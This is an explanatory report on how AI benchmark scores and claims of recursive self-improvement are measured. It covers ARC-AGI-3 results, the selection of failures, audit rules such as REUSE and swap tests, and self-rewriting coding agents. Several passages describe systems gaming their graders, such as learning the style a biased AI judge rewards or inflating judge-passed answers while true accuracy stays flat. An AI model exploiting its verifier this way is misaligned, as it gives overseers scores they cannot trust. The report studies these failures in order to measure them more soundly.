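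Both models were among the best at the time. Opus 4.6 reached 79.8% on Terminal-Bench in its best harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series. Their success on familiar kinds of test did not carry over to exploring an unfamiliar game, even though the same organisation had designed ARC-AGI-1 and the game benchmark to measure reasoning about new problems. A benchmark on which every model scores almost zero can't rank them, so this result doesn't show that other leaderboards ranked the models wrongly.

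The gap closed in under six months. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two results for that model on 3 September.

| Model and harness | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March to April | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
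| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September | 99.9% |

Only the first three rows measure progress. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize Foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The last run also used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Different software around the model could therefore fix most of what stopped Astra from solving more games in the standard harness.

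OpenAI concluded that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an artificial general intelligence, and the benchmark's history supports that caution. In March, the leading models were very useful for other tasks despite scoring near zero, so we have little reason to think that a score near 100% guarantees human-level ability beyond the benchmark.

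The rapid rise in scores rules out one popular reading of the March results, that this kind of AI system had reached a lasting limit. It is less clear why the scores rose. Their climb from a low start fits Greg Burnham's contingent account, in which developers build each ability separately, better than the strongest form of his deep account.

But models also improved on many other benchmarks between March and September, so their general ability might have reached the level these games require. Developers' records of what they trained on would help settle this, as would an unannounced test on equally unfamiliar games in a different format.

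### Learning from practice

People get better at a game by playing it repeatedly, but most benchmarks don't test whether AI systems do. For EBR-bench, Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. According to Epoch AI, the game requires long-term strategy and good decisions each turn, and image understanding doesn't limit the models' performance. An experienced player takes two to four hours to complete one run of the part used in the benchmark, and mastering the game can take dozens of runs.

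In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning. Over 30 runs, scores stayed roughly flat and far below those of expert players. But after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, the best models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched top players.

A higher average score does not show that a model is learning. Suppose one model scores 40 in every game, while another starts at 20 and climbs steadily to 50 over 30 games. The first has the higher average, 40 to 35, and would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard, but only the second has learned anything. To measure learning, researchers have to look at how scores change from the first game to the last.

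In an update on 7 October, Epoch AI reported that Astra had got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. A strategy built around one card is weak evidence of skill at the rest of the game, and even weaker evidence that the model can learn other games, although finding the card was an achievement and a good human player would use it too. The high scores therefore overstated the skill that EBR-bench is meant to measure, even though the model had apparently not seen any answers or broken any rules.

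### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Burnham warns that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models fail them. This applies to several of these cases, and the effect could be large. Suppose models do well on 90 of 100 new kinds of task and badly on 10, and each failure has a 90% chance of becoming well known but each success only 10%. People would then hear about nine failures and nine successes, and might conclude that AI fails at half of all new kinds of task.

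Benchmark designers add to this bias for good reasons. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) advises designers to look for places where models still struggle, for example by adding images or making tasks much longer. In one of its examples, a model has to match the parts of an IKEA product to the steps in the instruction manual, and the best models scored around 40%. A test like this is useful because it leaves room to measure progress, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are, since the designers were looking for one.

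A company that can choose which results to publish when it announces a model will tend to choose good ones. Shibaev and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave results for only two coding benchmarks. A list of famous failures has the opposite bias, so neither is a fair sample of what a model can do. Choosing the tasks before anyone knows how the models will do on them would give a fairer sample.

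It would also have to keep the tasks that models later master. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, recently seemed to be another weakness because the best models struggled to win it. Mantell and Stewart report that six months later the best models were winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, though Epoch AI puts their success rate on the hardest setting at 20% or less. Someone who drops the game because the basic setting is no longer difficult will keep finding that AI fails at everything on the list, even though it has improved.

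## Why a rising score does not show that a system is improving itself

The best models got much better at Slay the Spire in six months, but their win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from the work of earlier AI models. Even when an AI system visibly changes itself and its score goes up, the system may not have become any better at making changes.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

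Chen and colleagues' *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* separates one product claim from four process claims. It also distinguishes two uses of scores. A development score guides which changes to keep. An audit measures the result independently of those choices. It uses held-out tasks, which nobody used to choose among systems or changes, and a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors.

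Here is how the claims apply to the system that rewrites its own harness fifty times and climbs from 20% to 40%.

| Claim | What it means for this system | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final version solves more tasks than the original | An audit of both versions with the same budget |
| Accumulation | Performance rose over successive rounds | Audits of the versions it kept along the way, on one fixed set of tasks |
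| Repeatability | Another fifty rewrites from the same start would also produce a gain | Audits of at least two complete runs |
| Better improver | The system now makes better changes than it did at first | A swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget |
| Compounding | The later improvers' advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

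Some of these claims can be true of a system when others are not. Its scores may have stopped rising because little was left to improve, even though its improver got better. And a system whose improver never changes can still produce a better product and accumulate gains every time. Chen and colleagues point out that many useful systems are like this.

The same computing power might also have produced the gain without self-improvement. If one of fifty independent rewrites of the original harness would have scored 40%, building each rewrite on the previous one did not contribute to the gain.

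An ordinary leaderboard can support the claim that a product is better. If it keeps old entries and a fixed test, it can also show gains accumulating from one model to the next. But it contains no swap tests, and it can't show that a gain is repeatable, because no company develops the same model twice from scratch to check.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a system proposes 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference. It scores the original and every changed version, and keeps a change whenever the new score is higher than the current version's. Suppose the chance errors in the scores are independent and equally large.

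The system accepts the first proposal if it happens to score higher than the original, which has a probability of 1/2. It accepts the second only if that has the highest of three scores, with a probability of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

A log of the run would therefore show about four successful self-improvements. The final version has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that score is on average $2.51\sigma$ above the true value. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, roughly the standard error on a 500-task benchmark, the system would report a gain of about 5 points.

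| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points | 0 |

Chen and colleagues offer this as a reference point, not an estimate for real systems. In practice, all versions usually attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score. If any two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected reported gain from 99 proposals would halve to 2.5 points. With perfectly correlated errors, the system would accept no useless changes.

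In this example, if researchers audited the original and final versions on held-out tasks, the expected gain would be zero. But if they used the audit tasks to pick the best of several final versions, they would again be choosing the highest of several noisy scores. They can also estimate the false gain directly by running the same procedure with shuffled feedback as a null control. Shuffled feedback carries no information about which changes are good, so any measured gain must come from chance.

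### A final grader that shares the judge's bias

Held-out tasks don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided development. Suppose an AI judge prefers long, confident answers, and $b$ is the number of points this preference adds to a system's score. Let $\lambda$ be the share of that bias that the final grader has too. If the grader's other errors average out to zero, then

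$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{initial}})$$

on average. Say that a system's true performance rises by 2 points, but it also learns to write in the style the judge likes, which adds 15 points.

| Final grader | $\lambda$ | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| The development judge itself | 1 | 17 points |
| A grader that shares some of its taste | 0.6 | 11 points |
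| A grader with unrelated errors | 0 | 2 points |

A constant bias would not affect the measured gain, because it would add the same amount to the original and final scores. But a system that keeps the changes its judge scores highly will tend to increase the bias with each one.

Using another company's model as the final grader may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study by Chenyu Zhou in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. The AI judge in the Remote Labor Index also passed too much of the newer models' work.

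To estimate $\lambda$, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's preferences, such as a program that checks the answer, a fixed set of labelled examples or a panel of experts. They can often find one for mathematics and programming, though the faulty tests in SWE-bench show that even these references need checking. Claims of self-improvement are hardest to verify for essays, research plans and business advice, where such a reference is often unavailable. Some systems also rewrite their own judge as they run, so even their development scores aren't comparable between rounds.

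### When the system and its improver change together

Even perfect measurements of every round would not show whether the improver had got better, because it works on a different system each round and some systems are easier to improve than others.

In Chen and colleagues' example, systems A and B both score zero, but the expected gain is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, whichever improver works on them. A might be a badly designed program, and B a nearly finished one that crashes because of a single typo. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the gain per round rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The later improver then looks much better than the earlier one, although the choice of improver made no difference.

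The same record would fit the opposite explanation, that the improver accounts for the whole difference and the starting system for none of it.

| Combination | Seen in the run? | Gain if only the starting system matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver on A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later improver on B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Later improver on A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
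| Earlier improver on B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The explanations differ only on pairings of improver and starting system that never occurred, so a swap test creates one. Researchers make two copies of A, give one to each improver with the same budget, and audit the results. If both copies gain 0.1, the later improver is no better, at least when it starts from A. If the later improver's copy gains 0.8, that improver is better.

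Repeating the whole run wouldn't settle the question if the improver always depends on the system's state in the same way, because every run would pair the earlier improver with A and the later one with B. Comparing moments when the system had equal scores wouldn't help either, since A and B both score zero. Gains may also shrink while the improver gets better, because a system near the top of its benchmark has little left to gain.

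This reasoning requires that researchers can separate the improver from the system it works on. This is easy if the improver is a prompt or a harness. If one model both solves the tasks and proposes the changes, researchers can have the old and new versions of the model improve copies of a third system.

Swap tests can require many runs, because the same improver may do well in one run and badly in the next. Suppose the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and the later improver is truly 2 points better. Each improver would need about 35 runs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gave each improver three runs, which makes its inconclusive result less surprising. A clear result from one starting system may also not hold for another, so researchers should say whether they used one starting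 system or averaged over several.

A more common experiment lets the improver change in one run and freezes it in another. This shows whether letting it change helps over the whole run. But the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, so a better result doesn't prove that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same system.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of commercial models. Each generation starts with more data, better code and usually more computing power than the one before. If a company's scores rise faster after it begins using AI in its research, the AI may have helped, or the company may have started from a better position.

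### A stricter rule for accepting changes

A self-improving system usually tests its changes on the same benchmark hundreds of times. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that correcting for the number of tests doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because the system designs later changes in response to earlier results. They propose a rule called REUSE, which works as follows on pass-or-fail tasks.

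1. The system proposes $K$ changes, using separate development data.
2. A tester runs each changed version and the current one on the evaluation tasks, and counts only the tasks on which they differ. Say there are $M$ of these, and the changed version solves $n_+$ of them.
3. The tester calculates the chance that $M$ tosses of a fair coin would give at least $n_+$ heads.
4. A changed version passes if this chance is below a threshold. If several pass, the one with the largest gain replaces the current version.
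5. The system learns only which change won, or that none did. It never sees a score.

The last step limits what the system can learn about the evaluation tasks. With eight proposals, a round has nine possible outcomes, and each could lead the system to propose a different set of changes next. If the system has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. REUSE divides an overall error allowance $\alpha$ among all the comparisons that could arise in any history, so each comparison gets

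$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

Part of $\delta$ sets the threshold for the coin-toss test, and the rest is used to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. With $\alpha$ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the system accepts in the entire run is a real improvement on the kind of task in the evaluation set.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose $K$ is 8 and half of $\delta$ goes to the test. In the first round, a changed version that differs from the current one on 20 tasks has to win 18 of them, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level requires 15. By round 100, after five accepted changes, a changed version would need at least 69 wins without a loss. If the two versions then differed on only 50 tasks of a 500-task benchmark, even winning all 50 would not be enough. REUSE therefore suits evaluation sets with thousands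 of tasks.

Sun and colleagues tried it on a classification problem, predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. They repeated the experiment 30 times for each rule and counted an accepted change as false if it did not improve the classifier's performance on 50,000 held-out examples. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

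| Rule for accepting changes | True final gain (points) | Accepted changes per run | False changes in 30 runs | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 5% split evenly over all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

When selection was based only on the highest score, about a fifth of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Yet the final classifier was as good as the one REUSE produced, and its reported gain was less than half a point too high. Noisy selection did the classifier little harm in this experiment, probably because most of the changes were real improvements and the evaluation set was fairly large. The number of accepted changes was a less reliable guide to self-improvement, since someone who counted all 13 in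 a run as improvements would have been wrong about two or three of them.

It is also unclear why REUSE did so much better than splitting the 5% evenly. If both rules tested all eight proposals, REUSE would be stricter from its first accepted change onwards, but it accepted more than twice as many changes. The proposals that reached the test must have differed between the two rules. Sun and colleagues do allow a system to pick its best proposal on development data first and test only that one, which reduces $K$ to 1.

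REUSE protects against chance but not against a biased grader, because it guarantees gains only in what the grader measures. It also doesn't test the improver, so a system could pass every check with an improver that never changes.

### Chojecki's coefficient of self-improvement

Chojecki, who criticised benchmarks for being static, proposes to measure self-improvement itself. He describes learning as a loop in which a generator produces attempts, a verifier scores them, and an updater uses the scores to change the system. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games. It generated games by playing against itself, the rules of Go determined who had won, and a training procedure adjusted the network's weights.

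If $F$ is the system's score on a fixed battery of tests, the coefficient of self-improvement is the rate at which the score changes:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{dF}{dt}$$

A positive $\kappa$ means the score is rising, and a value near zero means it has plateaued. The top level of Chojecki's scale requires $\kappa$ to stay positive across many different batteries.

His main result is a condition under which noisy learning still raises the score. Let $\theta$ stand for the system's weights and $g$ for the gradient of $F$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The updater doesn't know $g$ exactly. It takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g + \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise from the generator and verifier that averages out to zero and has covariance $\Sigma$. A second-order expansion gives

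$$F(\theta + \eta(g+\xi)) \approx F(\theta) + \eta\, g^\top (g+\xi) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}(g+\xi)^\top H (g+\xi)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the score curves as the weights change. The terms with a single $\xi$ average out to zero, so the expected gain is

$$\eta |g|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(g^\top H g + \mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)\right)$$

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, however, Chojecki prints

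$$\eta |g|^2 - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

plus terms of order $\eta^3$. The noise term has the opposite sign, and the term $g^\top H g$ is missing, although it is of order $\eta^2$.

We can see why the sign matters in a system with a single weight. Let its score be $F = 10 - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. At $\theta = 1$ the score is 9, and the gradient and Hessian are both −2. With a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 4, we can calculate the expected gain exactly and compare.

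| Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.32 |
| Second-order expansion | 0.32 |
| Chojecki's printed equation | 0.44 |
| Printed equation with $H$ as the negative Hessian | 0.36 |

Near a peak the score curves downwards, so noise makes the system overshoot and lose points, but the printed equation adds points for noise. Reading $H$ as the negative Hessian corrects the sign and fits Chojecki's description of the term as a loss, though he calls $H$ simply the Hessian. The remaining error of 0.04 comes from the missing term.

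Chojecki then concludes that the score will rise, for small enough steps, if $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ is below some multiple of $|g|^2$. Near a peak, $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ is negative, so with the sign as printed, this condition would hold however noisy the verifier was. In the example, a noise variance of 100 satisfies the condition, yet at the same step size the system would lose 0.64 points on average.

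The longer derivation in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* avoids this problem. It uses a number $L$ that limits how strongly the score can curve in any direction, and subtracts the largest loss that curvature could cause. The score rises on average if

$$\rho |g|^2 > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2|g|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$ are the noise from the generator and the verifier, and $\rho$ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with the battery's. With $\rho$ = 1 and $L$ = 2, the one-weight system passes when the total noise is 4 and fails when it is 100, as it should. The idea behind the printed equation was therefore sound. Chojecki advises developers to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator because verifier noise is usually easier to reduce, though he acknowledges that the condition itself treats the two kinds of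 noise alike.

### Why κ does not identify self-improvement

The definition of $\kappa$ contains only a score and time. If a team of engineers raises a model's score from 40 to 50 over ten weeks by collecting better data, $\kappa$ is one point per week. It would be the same if the model did all of that work itself. Every system whose score rises has a positive $\kappa$, whoever runs the training, so the coefficient measures improvement without showing whether the system improved itself. Chojecki writes that the top level requires autonomous improvement, but to establish that, researchers would need separate evidence of who proposed, checked and made the changes.

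A system with a generator, a verifier and an updater isn't necessarily improving itself either. Chojecki proves that, under mild conditions, any smooth change to a system's weights can take this form, because he can always construct a verifier that would have produced the change. The change doesn't have to be an improvement, so even training that makes a model worse has such a verifier.

A rising $\kappa$ would not show that the improver had got better either. In the example with systems A and B, the gain per round rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the improver makes no difference. Whether $\kappa$ rises also depends on the scale of the score, and so does apparent acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

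The mathematics also assumes that the noise averages out to zero, so it doesn't cover biased verifiers. Suppose the one-weight system's verifier adds $3\theta$ to the true score, perhaps because a higher $\theta$ makes answers longer. From $\theta = 1$, the system would move towards 1.5, where the verifier's score is highest. The verifier's score would rise from 12 to 12.25 while the true score fell from 9 to 7.75. Smaller steps would only slow the decline. Averaging many judges with independent errors reduces noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all shared.

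Chojecki's longer paper includes a bias term, but the theorem assumes that it is negligible. He also recognises that a system may learn to exploit its verifier, and he sensibly recommends refreshing the verifier with new human data or stronger checks. He models this exploitation as a steady fall in $\rho$ during training, but presents the model as a heuristic and doesn't test it. When he analyses a model that checks its own answers, he sets $\rho$ close to 1 and blames failure on noise. Elsewhere he warns that such a verifier inherits the model's blind spots, which is a form of bias and probably a more serious problem than noise.

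Despite these limits, $\kappa$ could be a useful measure of how fast a product is improving. Chojecki suggests estimating it from scores before and after training with a fixed amount of compute. If the tasks are held out and the grader is independent, a series of these estimates would be good evidence that gains are accumulating.

### What 90 studies tested

To find out how often researchers collect the evidence their claims need, Chen and colleagues searched a public archive of research papers up to 17 October 2026 for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 90 studies in which researchers had run a system and described it in those terms.

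| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on held-out tasks | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Audits of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies that claimed accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A same-start comparison with matched budgets, among studies that claimed a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

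The 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant coded the studies first, and a human coder independently checked a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, 22 studies described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, only 45% used held-out tasks and 14% audited repeated runs.

Repeated runs are probably scarce largely because each one may involve training a model or running thousands of tasks. The work required explains less of the shortage of swap tests, because 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran some related comparison. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, three started from the same system without stating that the budgets were equal, and nine made other comparisons, such as with a different method.

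The census covers what researchers reported, so a missing test doesn't mean that a claim is false. It also leaves out companies' unpublished work and studies that use other names for self-improvement. Of the four studies that made the matched same-start comparison, three found that the later improver was better and one had mixed results.

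## What self-improvement experiments and laboratories have measured

Researchers who build self-improving agents usually use one benchmark score both to measure how well each version does its tasks and to choose which version writes the next one. Choosing this way makes sense only if agents that solve more tasks are also better at rewriting agents. Several groups have checked this, and the link looks weak.

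### Agents that rewrite their own code

The theoretical model for these systems is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a language model with a set of tools, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a language model in a simple harness with a command line and a file editor. The model's weights never change. Each round has four steps.

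1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and each working child it already has lowers that chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, the top performers go on to 200 tasks.
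4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In a simplified version of the selection rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children has a weight of 10, while an agent that scores 20% and has none has a weight of 20. So the system explores weaker agents, but among agents with the same number of children, the one with the higher score always has more weight.

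After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had given itself a more precise editing tool. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so some of the gain may come from doing more work per task.

A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the search tasks overstated the gain by 7.5 points. We would expect a gap like this after picking the best of 80 noisy scores, though with only 50 tasks it could also arise by chance without that selection.

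Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, and the gains tapered off early. This suggests that the later agents were better at rewriting code, though the comparison isn't a swap test. Zhang and colleagues list as a key assumption that coding scores reflect an agent's ability to improve itself. They argue that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, which is true, but fixing a reported bug is a rather different coding task from deciding what a coding agent lacks.

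*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system that relies on the score even more directly, because the highest-scoring agent so far always writes the next version. Benchmark results make up half of the score, and cost and speed make up a quarter each. Over 15 rewrites, which cost about $7,000, the share of tasks solved on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

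The 53% score is the highest of 16 measurements, and the final version scored 51%. Three successive versions scored 44%, 27% and 53%. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the change from one version to the next is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall rise is too large to be noise.

When Robeyns and colleagues repeated the procedure with competition mathematics and GPQA's science questions, they found little improvement. The agent mostly passed each question to o3-mini, a reasoning model that already did well on both tests. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent had built interrupted the model's reasoning and made it worse.

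People still design much of the process in these systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents are fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the procedure for generating improvement instructions is also fixed and specific to coding, which limits the system in other fields. The system it introduces can rewrite that procedure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that each rewrite usually responds to one agent's attempt at one task, often a recent failure. Its agents instead compare evidence across tasks and lineages before changing anything.

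### An agent's score and its best descendant

If a high score indicates a good improver, high-scoring agents should have the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on completed runs. For each agent, it compared the score the system had used when choosing parents with the highest score among that agent's descendants.

They also tried a different guide. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. For agent $a$, they add up the passes and failures of every agent in its clade $C(a)$:

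$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \text{passes}(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \big(\text{passes}(a') + \text{failures}(a')\big)}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 26 and 24, while agent B passes 24 and its children pass 32 and 34. A scores higher on its own, 50% to 40%. But with the children included, A's clade passes 80 of 180 attempts (44%) and B's passes 90 of 180 (50%), so the new rule would choose B to produce the next version.

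These are the correlations with the best descendant's score. The weighted figures give more influence to agents that had attempted more tasks.

| System and its guide | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, own performance | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own performance | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
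| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade's performance | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts its best descendant's score. A correlation of 0.44 means that the agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score, and 0.29 means less than a tenth.

Part of the weakness is probably noise. If chance moves scores as much as real differences between agents do, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of about 0.7 at most. A clade's pass rate combines many more attempts, which gives it an advantage that has nothing to do with heredity. Each system's figures also come from its own run, so the rows describe different agents. And each system picks the agents its guide favours more often, which gives those agents more descendants and more chances of a high maximum. That would inflate all the correlations. (To avoid an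 obvious circularity, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade's pass rate.)

Choosing parents by clade also led to slightly better agents. From the same 40% start on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0%. The gaps are two tasks each, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it ran its tests in parallel, so we can't attribute the difference to the clade rule alone.

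### Choosing the agent with the most room to improve

A more direct test gives several agents the same chance to produce improved versions. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Beneath the Surface* in November 2026, as part of a larger study of four methods for evolving harnesses. They ran each method with two harnesses on two benchmarks, τ³-Banking for general tasks and Terminal-Bench 2 for coding, which produced 16 evolved agents. The underlying model was always GPT-5.4.

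Each benchmark and harness then had a pool of four evolved agents. Each agent produced three new versions using the same procedure. The best parent was the agent whose new versions improved most, on average, over its own score on held-out tasks. The researchers checked how often the methods' usual selection rules, which rely on training or validation results, would have picked that parent.

| Benchmark | Harness | Usual rules | Random choice |
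|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | 25% |
| τ³-Banking | Codex | 8.8% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE | 59.5% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | 55.7% | 25% |

Picking at random would have worked better than using the scores on the general tasks, but on coding the scores were more than twice as good as chance. This partly fits the reasoning behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, since rewriting a harness is coding work.

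The evidence is thin, though, because each row has only one right answer, which the researchers identified from three new versions per parent and about 20 to 27 held-out tasks. The definition of "best" also favours weak parents. If one parent scores 70 and its new versions average 72, while another scores 60 and its new versions average 68, the second parent's versions show more improvement, but the first parent's versions are better agents. A developer who wants the best final agent might reasonably keep choosing the higher-scoring parent, at least near the end of a run.

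When the researchers applied stricter rules for keeping new versions, requiring a higher success rate and almost no losses on individual tasks, the best new version survived in only 6 of 16 pools, compared with 15 under the methods' own rules. A cautious developer may therefore discard the agent that would have led to the most improvement.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An agent's average score can rise even as it stops solving some tasks it could solve before. *Beneath the Surface* measured this by running every agent eight times on every task. Reliability is the average success rate over the eight runs, and coverage is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once. Reliability rose for 11 of the 16 evolved agents and coverage for 10, but all 16 lost some tasks that the original agent had solved. One evolved agent gained 5.2 points of reliability on τ³-Banking while gaining 13 tasks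 and losing 10.

Some of this turnover is chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so such tasks can enter or leave the covered set even if nothing has changed. But when the researchers read selected runs, they also found real differences, such as agents that stopped before finishing the work or passed wrong arguments to a tool.

Eight of the 11 agents with better reliability also cost more per attempt. *Beneath the Surface* cites an earlier study in which harness evolution had no consistent advantage over giving the original agent more attempts on a comparable budget.

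*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found larger trade-offs in a system with more freedom, where the agent could retrain its model's weights as well as rewrite its harness. The agent started from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and had ten rounds of up to three hours each. A separate controller checked only that each new version worked, not that it scored higher, and each accepted version ran the next round. In most runs, the agent didn't know which benchmarks the researchers would use.

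One run had only the general goal of improving the agent's capabilities without harming existing ones. Three others had a broad goal in one area.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| General | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
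| Agentic work | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Someone who saw only GPQA would conclude that the general run had made a clearly better agent, but SimpleQA alone would support the opposite conclusion. No run improved on all four benchmarks, and the run meant to improve command-line work produced the biggest gain in mathematics.

In three further runs, the agent knew its target benchmark and could ask for its score. This helped on Terminal-Bench (18.0%) and brought the AIME score to 60.0%. But the run aimed at SimpleQA ended at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it started.

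The sizes of these changes are uncertain because each condition had a single run. The AIME gain in the general run amounts to one problem out of 30. Qu and colleagues describe most of their published scores as averages over three trials, which should often give a fractional number of correct answers. But every AIME, GPQA and SimpleQA score in their main table corresponds to a whole number, which is very unlikely if the scores are averages. Perhaps they come from one trial each, or from a majority vote.

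The knowledge run is their main example of recursive improvement. The agent first changed its harness, and SimpleQA rose from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. This shows one gain building on another, but it doesn't show that the changed agent was better at making improvements than the original, because nobody gave the original the same chance to retrain the model.

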